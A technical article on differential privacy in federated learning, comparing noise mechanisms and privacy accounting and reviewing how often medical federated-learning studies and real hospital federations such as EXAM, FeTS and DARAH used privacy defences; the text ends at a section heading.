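Sending fewer parameters helps in both settings. *Belt and Braces*, an overview of the field in *Communications of the ACM*, lists several ways to do this, such as sending only the most important parameters or a low-rank approximation of the update. As the table shows, cutting a model from a million trainable parameters to 10,000 reduces the noise tenfold, as much as having ten times as many clients would. With ten hospitals, the noise would still be 37 times as long as the signal.

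*Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Geyer et al., 2017) was the first work to hide whole clients in federated learning. Its experiments also showed that accuracy could be high "when sufficiently many parties are involved". McMahan and colleagues simulated training on a public dataset of text from 763,430 users. Their ordinary next-word model reached 17.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. With noise, and with 5,000 users per round to dilute it, the model matched that accuracy with a privacy guarantee of (4.6, 10⁻⁹), but training took about 60 times as much computation. A technology company can dilute the noise by recruiting more phones, but this is usually not an option for a hospital network, which has a fixed number of hospitals.

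### Why Gaussian noise and not Laplace?

Differential privacy began with noise from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Laplace noise gives a guarantee with δ = 0 because the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without a person's data never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$. Gaussian noise cannot give this guarantee at any finite ε, as *Lower Bounds for Rényi Differential Privacy in a Black-Box Setting* (2022) points out. Far out in the tails of a normal distribution, the ratio grows without limit.

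At ε = 1, the Gaussian mechanism needs less noise than the Laplace mechanism for models with about seven or more parameters. For a single number, Laplace noise is smaller, with a standard deviation of 1.41C against 3.73C for Gaussian noise. But Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. If an update of length C is spread evenly over a million parameters, each one changes by C/1,000 and the changes add up to 1,000C. Each coordinate then needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1,414C, while Gaussian noise still needs only 3.73C. The ratio between the two grows with the square root of the number of parameters.

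A federation could instead clip the sum of each update's absolute values to C, which would keep the Laplace noise small. But this would shrink evenly spread updates by a factor of up to 1,000, removing most of the signal before the server added any noise.

With the Gaussian mechanism, the number of people needed to release $k$ averages at a fixed accuracy is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$, compared with $k$ for the Laplace mechanism (Bun and Steinke, 2016, *Concentrated Differential Privacy*).

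This is probably the main reason Gaussian noise dominates research on federated learning. In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, a systematic review of more than 70 articles, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2024) call the Gaussian mechanism the most commonly used mechanism for differential privacy in this setting. They find Laplace noise mainly in work on local differential privacy, where each client adds all the noise itself and researchers usually want δ = 0. The review covers published research, so it does not show how often deployed federations use either mechanism.

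### Adding up the rounds

The calibration so far covers one round, but federations train for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and an observer may see the result of each. The crudest way to account for this is to add up the ε and δ values from every round. A hundred rounds at (1, 10⁻⁵) would then come to (100, 10⁻³), which gives no useful guarantee.

That sum is far too pessimistic, because the privacy loss is random and rarely near its limit in every round. For Gaussian noise, the loss in each round follows a normal distribution, and independent normal variables add up to another normal variable whose mean and variance are the sums of the individual ones. Bun and Steinke built a measure around this fact, called zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours $x$ and $x'$ and all $\alpha > 1$,

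$$D_\alpha\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(x')\big) \le \rho\,\alpha$$

where $D_\alpha$, the Rényi divergence, measures how different two distributions are and gives more weight to rare extreme outputs as α increases. In effect, the condition requires the privacy loss to be no more spread out than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. One Gaussian release has $\rho = 1/(2z^2)$, and the values simply add, so T rounds cost

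$$\rho = \frac{T}{2z^2}$$

To turn ρ back into ε and δ, Bun and Steinke use the fact that the chance of the loss exceeding ρ + λ is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(4\rho)}$. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for λ gives

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With z = 3.73 and 100 rounds, ρ is 100/27.8 ≈ 3.59. The square root of 3.59 × 11.51 is 6.43, so ε = 3.59 + 2 × 6.43 ≈ 16.5. Noise that gives ε = 1 in one round therefore gives ε ≈ 16.5 after 100 rounds.

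The conversion is slightly loose. Dwork and Rothblum's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), which came shortly before Bun and Steinke's paper of the same name, showed that the total privacy loss of repeated Gaussian releases is exactly normally distributed. A hundred rounds at z = 3.73 therefore reveal exactly as much as one round at z = 0.373, for which Balle and Wang's condition gives an ε of about 14.4.

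To see what these numbers mean for an attack, suppose an observer sees every noisy total, knows all the other clients' updates, and wants to know whether one client took part. If that client's update has length C in every round, the best possible test has an AUC of 0.58 after one round, barely better than guessing, and 0.97 after 100 rounds. The membership attack on the four-hospital MRI-to-CT federation, which added no noise, reached 0.92 to 0.99. A real attacker would know far less, so the practical protection may be better, but after 100 rounds the mathematical guarantee is mostly gone.

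A federation must multiply the noise by ten to bring the total over 100 rounds back to ε = 1. With a million parameters, the noise would rise to 3.7C for 10,000 phones and 3,730C for ten hospitals.

### Random participation

Phones get further protection because most of them sit out most rounds. If each client joins a round with probability q, and the observer can't tell who joined, any given client's data probably played no part in that round. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) restates the standard analysis, in which a step that is (ε, δ)-private for those who take part becomes roughly (qε, qδ)-private for everyone in the pool when ε is at most 1. At ε = 1 and q = 0.01, the precise privacy loss per round is about 0.017. Over T steps, the total privacy loss grows roughly in proportion to $q\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

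The simple formula for ρ does not include this benefit. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) accounts for it with the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss under random sampling. For the same training, with q = 0.01, z = 4 and 10,000 steps, this method gave ε = 1.26, while the best general-purpose composition theorem gave a looser bound of 9.34. Later work, including *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019), refined the calculation. Kairouz, Agarwal and their co-authors used the refined calculation for the Gaussian baselines in the experiments described below.

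McMahan and colleagues calculated how ε grows for different populations, all with z = 1. They set δ slightly below one over the number of users.

| Users in total | Users per round | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 8.49 | 187 |
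| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If the same 1,000 users took part in all of the first 1,000 rounds, the formula for ρ would give an ε of about 670 instead of 1.28. Over long training runs, sampling matters even more than the amount of noise.

In the same experiments, with z fixed at 1 and about 5,000 rounds, cutting the sample from 5,000 users per round to 1,250 lowered ε from 4.6 to 2.0, since each user took part less often. But the same noise was averaged over fewer users, and estimated accuracy fell from 17.5% to 16.3%. Only a larger population improves privacy without this loss of accuracy. With 100 million users and 5,000 per round, the same training would have given an ε of about 1.2.

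Hospitals normally join every round, so their sampling rate q is 1 and they get no privacy benefit from sampling. Truly uniform sampling is unrealistic even for phones, according to *Belt and Braces*, because the set of available phones keeps changing and phones drop out unpredictably. DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds, does not need uniform sampling. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023) applies DP-FTRL to client updates.

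### Hiding a record or hiding a client

The procedure described so far is DP-FedAvg, which clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the average. Its unit of privacy is the client, so when the client is a hospital, the guarantee is much stronger than any patient needs.

The alternative is to run DP-SGD, the algorithm from Abadi and colleagues' paper, inside each hospital. At every local training step the hospital does the following:

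1. It picks a random batch, including each record with a fixed probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch and clips each one to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate, and divides by the batch size.
4. It moves the parameters by this noisy average.

Each hospital adds noise before it sends anything out, so the server, the other hospitals and whoever receives the final model see only protected results. If no patient attends two hospitals, each patient's privacy loss depends only on the hospital that holds their record, and adding more hospitals does not increase it.

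Protecting single records instead of whole hospitals greatly reduces the noise in the average, because each addition of noise covers more protected units. Suppose ten hospitals hold 1,000 records each and take one step on all their records, with a million parameters and z = 3.73. Each hospital adds its own noise to a sum over its 1,000 records. The noise in the server's average is then about 1.2C long, compared with 373C when the protected unit is a hospital. If the hospitals could add noise just once for all 10,000 records, its length would fall to 0.37C, the same as for 10,000 phones.

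The drawback is that the privacy accounting must count local steps as well as rounds. Hospital C in the three-hospital example takes 150 steps a round, each on a batch of 20 of its 600 records, so q = 1/30. After 100 rounds it has taken 15,000 steps. The privacy loss grows roughly with $q\sqrt{T}$, so with the same noise it is about four times as large for C's patients as in Abadi and colleagues' example of 10,000 steps at q = 0.01. Patients at small hospitals lose the most privacy because each record appears in a larger share of the batches.

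Record-level privacy also weakens quickly as a patient's number of records grows. Bun and Steinke prove that ρ-zCDP for one record gives $k^2\rho$-zCDP for a group of $k$ records. A patient with ten scans therefore loses as much privacy in one release as a patient with one scan loses in a hundred. At z = 3.73, one release has an ε of about 14 for the patient with ten scans, compared with 1 for the patient with one. Hospitals can avoid this by clipping each patient's combined contribution, but they then have to group records by patient before training.

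Record-level noise also does not hide facts about a hospital as a whole, such as an unusually high rate of a certain diagnosis. Fu and colleagues describe experiments by Naseri and colleagues in which record-level noise defended against membership inference but not against attribute inference, which deduces a sensitive characteristic. The review recommends record-level privacy for cross-silo federations and client-level privacy for cross-device ones. Record-level privacy is a sensible default for medical partners who worry mainly about individual patients.

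### Who adds the noise?

A client-level guarantee also depends on who adds the noise. Central noise, which the server adds, protects clients from each other and from the model's recipients, but not from the server.

With local noise, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, so the average contains $n$ full-strength noise vectors instead of one. These partly cancel, so the noise in the average is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as with central noise. The strict definition of local privacy requires still more noise. Fu and colleagues explain that it has no neighbouring datasets and must make any two possible inputs hard to tell apart, which doubles the sensitivity to 2C.

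With distributed noise, each of the $n$ clients adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC/\sqrt{n}$ to its update and sends the result through secure aggregation. The sum of independent normal variables is normal and their variances add, so the total noise has standard deviation $zC$, the same as when the server adds it centrally.

| Noise | Each client adds, per coordinate | Noise in the average, 10 clients | Noise in the average, 10,000 clients | Whom clients must trust |
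|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Nothing | 373C | 0.37C | The server, with every update |
| Local | 3.73C | 1,180C | 37C | Nobody else |
| Distributed | 3.73C divided by √n | 373C | 0.37C | Secure aggregation, and enough other clients to add their shares |

(The figures are for a million parameters and z = 3.73, without the doubling for the strict local definition.)

With distributed noise, each client adds a share of the total. Among 10,000 phones, each share has a standard deviation of 0.037C per coordinate, which gives the updates almost no protection if secure aggregation fails. The total noise also falls short if clients drop out or lie about adding their shares. Dishonest partners matter more in a small federation. If three hospitals each add a third of the variance and two of them collude, those two can subtract their own noise, leaving the third protected only by its own share. Its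 effective z falls from 3.73 to 2.15, and its ε for one round rises from 1 to about 1.8. The partners could avoid this by adding larger shares, but the model would be noisier.

### Noise in whole numbers

Ordinary Gaussian noise is continuous, so it does not fit into secure aggregation, which works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit. Computers also cannot represent continuous values exactly, and Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021) note in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* that the resulting rounding errors can break the privacy guarantee. Researchers have therefore designed noise that takes only whole-number values.

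Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, use the discrete Gaussian, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Each client clips its update and divides it by a small rounding step. It then rotates the update with a transformation that all clients share, which spreads large values over many coordinates so that few risk wrapping around. Next it rounds each value at random to a neighbouring whole number: 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%, so the rounding is right on average. Rounding can lengthen the update, and a longer update needs more noise, so the client rounds again if the result is too long. Finally it adds its share of discrete Gaussian noise and passes the result to secure aggregation. The server receives the total and reverses the rotation and scaling.

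The sum of two discrete Gaussian variables is not itself a discrete Gaussian, but Kairouz and colleagues proved that it is extremely close to one at practical settings and bounded the small extra privacy loss. The overall error then grows in the same way as with central noise. In simulations on handwritten characters and text from the programming site Stack Overflow, 16 bits per parameter were enough to nearly match ordinary central Gaussian noise.

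The approximation is worst when very many clients each add very little noise. The Skellam mechanism avoids this problem because sums of independent Skellam variables are exactly Skellam. Its noise is the difference between two independent draws from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. Every common statistics package can draw Poisson numbers, whereas engineers would have to write their own sampler for the discrete Gaussian and could make mistakes that ruin the privacy guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the privacy loss exceeds that of Gaussian noise by a proportion that shrinks as the variance grows and is negligible at practical settings. In their simulations on the same two datasets, the Skellam mechanism was as accurate as the continuous Gaussian mechanism.

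With both designs, users no longer have to trust the company's server with their individual updates, and the model loses almost no accuracy. Neither design needs less noise than central differential privacy, so a federation of ten hospitals is still at the same disadvantage compared with one of 10,000 phones.

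## How often do medical federated-learning studies use a privacy defence?

About one in ten published medical federated-learning studies uses differential privacy, and about one in five uses differential privacy or homomorphic encryption. Between a third and a half use some defence beyond keeping data local, depending mainly on whether reviewers count sharing only part of the model as a defence. Nearly all of these studies are simulations, in which one research team holds all the data and divides them among simulated hospitals. Depending on the review, between 3% and 9% of studies trained a model across institutions that each held their own data. None of the reviewers who counted defences reported a separate rate for those studies.

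### Nine reviews, nine denominators

Two large reviews report how many studies went beyond simulation. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) is based on a search of PubMed, the main index of medical journals. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is based on a search that also included engineering and general science journals. Two smaller reviews recorded both real-world training and privacy defences. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers healthcare in general, and *Federated learning in cancer imaging* (Shi, Li and Cai, 2026) covers scans and tissue images for 11 types of cancer.

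The other five recorded defences but made no firm count of real-world training. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2023) included only papers that proposed a new method. *Federated and Distributed Learning Applications for Electronic Health Records* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covered tabular data, such as blood tests and diagnoses. *Federated learning frameworks* (Chavero-Diez, Hernandez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) compared the available software with 22 biomedical case studies, and *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* (Fiaz, Kanwal and Al-Said Ahmad, 2025) reviewed work on mental health. *SoK: Assessing the State of Applied Federated Machine Learning* (Müller, Stäbler and colleagues, 2023) covered every industry, and about 40% of its papers were medical.

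| Review | Search period | What the reviewers kept | Papers kept (records found) | Trained across real institutions or devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitsik and colleagues | 2016 to 2026 | Healthcare papers in PubMed | 772 (1,338) | 25 (3.2%) |
| Teo and colleagues | To August 2023 | Healthcare articles in English | 612 (22,693) | About 32 (5.2%) |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | To May 2024 | Studies that ran federated learning on healthcare data | 107 (1,149) | 10 (9.3%) |
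| Shi and colleagues | January 2019 to August 2026 | Original studies of cancer imaging | 68 (6,361) | 6 (8.8%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | January 2015 to February 2023 | New methods only | 89 (422) | No count |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | To August 2022 | Studies of structured medical data | 34 (1,160) | No count |
| Chavero-Diez and colleagues | 2016 to 2024 | Biomedical case studies in journals | 22 | No count |
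| Fiaz and colleagues | To January 2025 | Mental-health studies that also used cloud or edge computing and passed a quality check | 17 (1,104) | "A few" pilots |
| Müller and colleagues | 2016 to November 2021 | Applied papers in any industry | 74 (3,467) | No count |

### How rare is training across real institutions?

The four percentages in the last column differ by a factor of almost three, largely because the reviews use different denominators. Li, Xu and colleagues rejected 597 of the 704 papers they read in full, so their rate is 10 deployments out of the remaining 107. If they had found 25 deployments, as Pitsik and colleagues did, their rate would have been 23%.

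The drop from 5.2% to 3.2% is not evidence that real-world use has become rarer. By August 2023 Teo and colleagues had found about 32 studies with real-life application, more than Pitsik and colleagues found almost three years later. Published deployments can't have disappeared in the meantime, but Pitsik and colleagues searched a single index that leaves out much of the engineering literature, and they counted only what they judged to be genuine deployments.

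Reviewers also have to decide how to classify studies that fall between a simulation and a deployment. Of the 68 studies Shi and colleagues reviewed, 34 split a dataset arbitrarily, 32 kept each hospital's images together but still trained on data held in one place, and only 6 ran the training across separate institutions. Some studies did more than one of these. Li, Xu and colleagues found that 37 of their 107 studies used data with a natural division, such as by hospital, but only 10 were deployments. Counting every study with "multi-institutional" data as a deployment would overestimate real-world use several times over.

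Whether a study is a simulation or a deployment matters more for privacy than for accuracy. In a simulation, updates go only to people who already have the data, so leaving out a defence exposes no one. Much of the data is also public. Of the 72 experiments in the papers that Li, Liu and colleagues reviewed, 45 used publicly accessible datasets. The rate of defences among simulations therefore shows how often researchers choose to study defences, but it is a poor measure of how often patients are protected by them.

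### How many studies use differential privacy or encryption?

| Review | Any defence beyond data localisation | Differential privacy | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 68 papers | 32 (47%) | 7 (10%) | Part of the model or other selected information 16, homomorphic encryption 6, blockchain 2, other 2 |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, 107 papers | 41 (38%) | Included in the 41, no separate count | Encryption, partial sharing and other techniques, no separate counts |
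| Müller and colleagues, 74 papers, all industries | 25 (34%) | The most common, no separate count | Secure multi-party computation, then homomorphic encryption |
| Chavero-Diez and colleagues, 22 papers | 7 (32%) | 3 (14%) | Encryption 2, secure multi-party computation 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 89 papers | No total | 6 (7%) | Homomorphic encryption 13, other or unspecified encryption 6, some layers only 12 |
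| Li, Liu and colleagues, 34 papers | No total | 5 (15%) | No count |
| Fiaz and colleagues, 17 papers | A minority | 2 or 3 (12% to 18%) | Some encryption, no secure aggregation |

Secure multi-party computation is a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties calculate a joint result without seeing each other's inputs. Secure aggregation is one example.

Differential privacy appears in 7% to 18% of the papers in the five reviews that counted it. The combined total is 23 or 24 of 230 papers, or about 10%, but this is only a rough guide because the reviews overlap. Two of the five differential-privacy papers in Li, Liu and colleagues' review, one led by Dayan and one by Sadilek, are also among Chavero-Diez and colleagues' 22 case studies.

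Shi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues give enough detail to compare on a stricter measure, the share of papers that use differential privacy or homomorphic encryption. In Shi and colleagues' review, 36 of 68 studies relied on data localisation only, which leaves 32 with another defence. The counts for individual defences add up to 33, so exactly one study must have combined two kinds. Differential privacy or homomorphic encryption was therefore used in 12 or 13 of the 68 studies, or 18% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues' reference lists show one paper that used both, so the total is 6 + 13 − 1 = 18 of 89, or 20%. The shares are almost the same, although the two reviews cover different papers and periods.

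Where the reviewers describe the noise, it is nearly always Gaussian. Five of the six differential-privacy papers in Zhang and colleagues' review added Gaussian noise to the data the clients exchanged. The sixth used TensorFlow Privacy, a Google library whose standard training algorithm also adds Gaussian noise. Among the mental-health studies, Fiaz and colleagues describe one that perturbed each client's update before it was sent and one that added Gaussian noise at the server. One of the kidney-cancer studies in Shi and colleagues' review added Gaussian noise to the model's parameters. Fu and colleagues found the same in federated learning generally.

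None of these counts comes with an ε, a δ or a unit of privacy, so they don't distinguish a study with a total ε of 1 from one with a total ε of 14, or a study that protected single images from one that protected whole hospitals. The reviewers also did not record whether the clients or the server clipped anything before adding noise, and without clipping there is no guarantee. The 7% to 18% is therefore best read as the share of papers that describe their method as differentially private, and the share with a meaningful guarantee can only be smaller. Fiaz and colleagues add that the mental-health studies that applied differential privacy barely examined the trade-off between privacy budget and accuracy.

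### What counts as a defence?

The reviewers defined a privacy defence differently. The largest group of defences in Shi and colleagues' review is partial information sharing, in which clients send only some layers, features or statistics instead of the whole model. If it is excluded, the share of studies with a defence falls from 47% to about 24%. Shi and colleagues say that partial sharing doesn't necessarily give formal guarantees comparable to those of dedicated privacy techniques.

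Many researchers who share only part of a model do so at least partly to save bandwidth. The review by Zhang and colleagues lists 12 papers under privacy-preserving communication because their clients exchanged only some of the layers, but it also lists ten of them as using the same step to reduce the amount of data sent. The smaller upload may still reveal less about patients, but counting it as a defence makes it look like a decision about privacy.

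Li, Xu and colleagues include knowledge distillation among the techniques in their 41 papers. In this method, clients share their models' predictions on a common set of examples instead of parameters. Two of the cancer-imaging studies used a blockchain, a shared log that makes it hard to alter past entries unnoticed. The log can show who sent which update and when, but it doesn't hide what the update contains. Shi and colleagues' "other" category includes routing messages through an intermediate server and concealing which clients a shared model came from.

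Encrypting updates can also leave other information exposed. Li, Xu and colleagues found that studies often shared data distributions, and the sample sizes that federated averaging needs, without protection. Zhang and colleagues noted the same problem in nearly all the papers they reviewed that used federated averaging, and warned that an intruder could use the sample sizes to see which hospitals hold the most data. For a rare disease, the number of cases at one hospital may itself be sensitive.

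Counts of privacy defences can be imprecise even when they cover only a few papers. Chavero-Diez and colleagues report seven papers with a defence in their review, but they attribute differential privacy to three, encryption to two and secure multi-party computation to one, which accounts for only six.

### What a paper's silence means

Most reviewers counted a defence only if the paper mentioned it. Chavero-Diez and colleagues write that the other 15 case studies were not using a privacy technique "or at least are not reporting" one. They suggest that researchers may concentrate on their model's performance and say little about the system it ran on. Only six of the 22 papers named the software framework they used.

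A study that doesn't mention differential privacy almost certainly didn't use it. Differential privacy usually lowers accuracy and has to be tuned, so researchers who used it would have good reason to say so, if only to explain their results. A study that doesn't mention encryption in transit may still have used it, because such encryption is routine in any system that sends data over the internet and has no effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues report that 70 of their 89 papers exchanged data unencrypted, and only three of the others discussed encrypting the connection. The 70 probably include many studies that used encryption without mentioning it, as well as simulations with no connection to encrypt.

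Researchers might not mention secure aggregation in a real deployment if their software provides it, but they tend to report the extra computation it needs and the work of handling clients that drop out. In a simulation it changes almost nothing about the trained model, so researchers studying accuracy have little reason to include it. Fiaz and colleagues found that none of the 17 studies they reviewed used secure aggregation. That finding is firm for the published work, but most of those studies were simulations or small pilots, and the same result would be more worrying for 17 services in daily use.

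Readers usually can't check the code to see whether a study used a privacy defence. Only 10 of the 89 papers in Zhang and colleagues' review and 29 of the 107 in Li, Xu and colleagues' review came with public code. Zhang and colleagues also found 20 papers that said only that clients exchanged "model parameters", without making clear whether these were weights, gradients or something else.

We can't tell from the software how often studies use a privacy defence either. Li, Xu and colleagues compared 13 frameworks, 12 of which support differential privacy, including NVIDIA's FLARE and the open-source Flower. But 78 of the 107 studies they covered ran on custom code, and another 16 didn't report their software. Studies that used a framework with differential privacy may not have switched it on.

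### How the choice of papers inflates the count

A search that favours papers about differential privacy will overstate how often medical federated-learning studies use it. *A Review of Privacy Enhancement Methods for Federated Learning in Healthcare Systems* (2023) is an extreme example. It covers 40 papers sorted by their approach to privacy or security, from differential privacy to blockchain, so nearly all of them have some defence by design. The review is useful as a catalogue of methods, but the share of its papers that use differential privacy does not show how common the method is in the field.

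The same effect occurs, less visibly, in reviews that look like surveys of practice. Chavero-Diez and colleagues included "Differential privacy" and "Privacy preservation in FL" among their search terms. Fiaz and colleagues scored each candidate paper from 0 to 2 on five questions and kept those with at least 7 points out of 10. Two of the questions were whether the paper explicitly discussed privacy or security and whether its privacy or security techniques contributed to its goals. A paper that scored 0 on both could reach at most 6 points, so it was excluded. Even in this selected group, most studies had no formal defence beyond federated learning.

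Excluding papers can also skew the rate. Zhang and colleagues identified 214 papers applying federated learning to healthcare and excluded the 125 that used existing methods unchanged. Of the 89 they reviewed, 7% used differential privacy. If none of the excluded papers used it, the rate among all 214 would be below 3%. The rate could also be higher than 7%, because papers that added a standard differential-privacy library to a standard method would have been excluded for not presenting a new method.

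Reviewers sometimes also count proposals as working defences. In the mental-health review, one table lists homomorphic encryption for two studies, although the text describes it as proposed but never carried out. The same table marks two studies as using differential privacy but leaves that column blank for a third, a system for detecting depression from social-media posts, which other tables in the review describe as adding differentially private noise. Fiaz and colleagues say that most of the studies that mentioned differential privacy presented it as future work. Li, Liu and colleagues say only that their five papers "addressed" the integration of differential privacy, which may include papers that just discussed it.

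The 34 papers in Li, Liu and colleagues' review contain 72 separate experiments, seven of them in Sadilek's paper, which is one of the five on differential privacy. The rate per paper could therefore differ considerably from the rate per experiment. Neither rate is weighted by the number of patients or hospitals, so one large federation with thousands of patients counts no more than a test on a few hundred public images.

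Most of these biases push the figure for differential privacy up, and authors who used it would probably say so. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that only a small minority of medical federated-learning papers use it, though the exact percentage is much less certain. The figures for encryption are even less reliable, because authors have less reason to report it and less reason to use it in simulations.

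### Is there a rate for real deployments alone?

The published counts don't show how often real-world medical federated-learning studies use a privacy defence, because the reviewers counted real-world studies and defences separately. In Shi and colleagues' review, 6 studies trained across real institutions and 7 used differential privacy, so anywhere from none to all 6 of the real-world studies could have used it. Li, Xu and colleagues counted 10 deployments and 41 studies that protected their updates, so anywhere from none to all 10 of the deployments could have had that protection.

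Among the reviewers who looked specifically for genuine deployments, Pitsik and colleagues have the largest set. Their abstract lists "unvalidated privacy mechanisms" among the barriers that remain pervasive, along with complex infrastructure, differences between hospitals' data and incomplete labels. The phrase suggests that at least some federations have defences that nobody has shown to work, but the abstract doesn't give the number of such federations. Teo and colleagues also don't state in their abstract how many of their real-life applications had a defence.

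*Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (2025), a French study of lung-cancer care, offers indirect evidence that federated studies rarely add a privacy defence. The researchers connected hospital data in Toulouse, Reims and at the Foch centre, and tested differential privacy on the results. They knew of no earlier real-world study that had combined federated analytics with another privacy-enhancing technique such as differential privacy. Federated analytics runs statistical queries, such as averages and counts, across sites without training a shared model, so the claim does not cover federated learning. It also rests on the studies the researchers knew of, not on a systematic search.

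Applying the general rate of one in ten to deployments would be a guess, because the true rate could be higher or lower. Hospitals that share updates with outsiders have a reason to protect them that researchers running simulations lack, and ethics boards or data-protection officers may require protection. But noise reduces accuracy more in a small federation, and hospitals have to accept that loss in a model that clinicians may rely on, whereas researchers can report a poor simulation result without affecting care.

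The samples are also too small to give a stable percentage. One in ten of Pitsik and colleagues' 25 deployments would be two or three. Even if Shi and colleagues' six real-world studies were a random sample of deployments and none had used differential privacy, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still run from zero to 46%. Published papers are not a random sample, since some federations produce several papers and others, especially commercial ones, produce none. For now, the only way to find out which privacy defences real federations used is to examine each one.

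## What protected the federations that ran across real hospitals?

None of the four medical federations described below used Gaussian noise. EXAM and FeTS, both large and international, encrypted their connections and added no noise. FeTS also used trusted hardware. A French study called DARAH added Laplace noise to summary statistics but not to the regressions that answered its medical question. A Swedish study compared noise with homomorphic encryption, but all of its data had been on a single platform before the federation began.

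### EXAM and FeTS

In 2020, 20 institutions on five continents, most of them hospitals, trained a model called EXAM to predict how much oxygen an emergency patient with suspected COVID-19 would need over the next one to three days (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*). EXAM used a chest X-ray and 21 items from the patient's record, and the sites prepared 16,148 cases. Its average AUC was above 0.92. On the sites' own test patients, it did 16% better than the models each site had trained alone.

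SSL encrypted the updates only in transit, so the server could read each hospital's update. When training finished, the system also sent the best local models to all the sites for testing. A curious hospital could therefore learn about the others directly from their models, without subtracting its own contribution from the shared model.

Flores and colleagues also tested another defence, in which each site ranked its parameter changes by size and sent only the largest. The model performed about as well when sites shared 25% of the changes as when they shared all of them. This method adds no noise and has no ε, but Flores and colleagues wrote of "partial weight sharing, and other differential privacy techniques", and mentioned random noise only as a possible variation.

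That wording may have affected the counts in the previous section. The published version, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021), appears to be the Dayan paper that Li, Liu and colleagues list among their five on differential privacy. If it reports the same experiment as the preprint, one of those five did not use differential privacy.

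FeTS, short for Federated Tumor Segmentation, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients. Of these sites, 49 trained on their own data. Another 16 had contributed 231 cases to an existing public dataset, which took part as a single extra client, and the other six held their 590 cases back for testing. On the sites' validation cases, the final model outlined the tumour core 33% better than a model trained on the public data alone.

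FeTS used TLS, the current standard for transport encryption, and trusted execution environments. Pati and colleagues considered these protections sufficient for "a collaborative network of trusted sites" whose staff had verified one another's identities through personal contact. They discussed differential privacy as an option and noted that it can make a model less useful.

Sites also limited the harm from a leak by converting the scans to a format without patient details and removing everything except the brain, so that nobody could reconstruct a face. A successful gradient inversion would therefore have revealed an anonymous brain image. These steps don't protect against membership inference by someone who already has the patient's scan and can process it in the same way.

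The FeTS team released its final model publicly, and neither of its defences protects a released model.

### DARAH: noise on statistics from 149 patients

DARAH did use differential privacy, but for federated analytics rather than for training a machine-learning model. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* describes how Toulouse and Reims university hospitals and Foch hospital, near Paris, compared lung-cancer care before and after the first wave of COVID-19. Toulouse and Reims each enrolled 50 patients, and Foch enrolled 49. The researchers wanted to know whether the two periods differed in how long first-line treatment lasted and how the disease progressed over 24 months.

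Each hospital kept pseudonymised records on isolated machines. Researchers connected through a private network to a central node, which sent queries to the hospitals and combined the answers. The hospitals ran DataSHIELD, an open-source system that allows only approved functions and blocks results that could identify someone, such as counts below a set threshold. DARAH kept DataSHIELD's default settings, which also forbid publishing a minimum or maximum value, since either may belong to one unusual patient.

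DataSHIELD had no compatible tool for differential privacy, so the team wrote one, dsPrivacy. Each hospital adds Laplace noise to its own results before sending them. The unit of privacy is a patient, and δ is 0.

#### Why ε reached 60

The researchers first tried values of ε closer to 1, but the noise made the results unusable. They settled on ε = 5 for simple statistics and ε = 60 for t-tests, which check whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

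The small groups explain most of this. Each hospital had about 25 patients per period, so if the software caps treatment durations at 1,000 days, changing one patient's duration could move the hospital's average by up to 40 days. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise on that average has a standard deviation of 57 days. Combining three hospitals reduces it to 33 days, which is still large compared with the 75-day difference between the two periods. At ε = 5, the combined standard deviation falls to about 7 days.

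Counts need much less noise, because one patient changes a count by only one. Of the 28 counts in the study's comparison of the two periods, 19 were still exact after noise was added, and only one was off by more than one patient.

The noise distorted extreme values more. The noisy maximum treatment duration was 1,359.5 days for the first period, 827.1 for the second and 524.8 for both together, although a true overall maximum cannot be lower than the maximum for either period. The noisy average durations were off by 10 and 32 days. Even with ε = 60, the p-value for the difference in duration fell from 0.09 to 0.051.

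#### Adding up the budget

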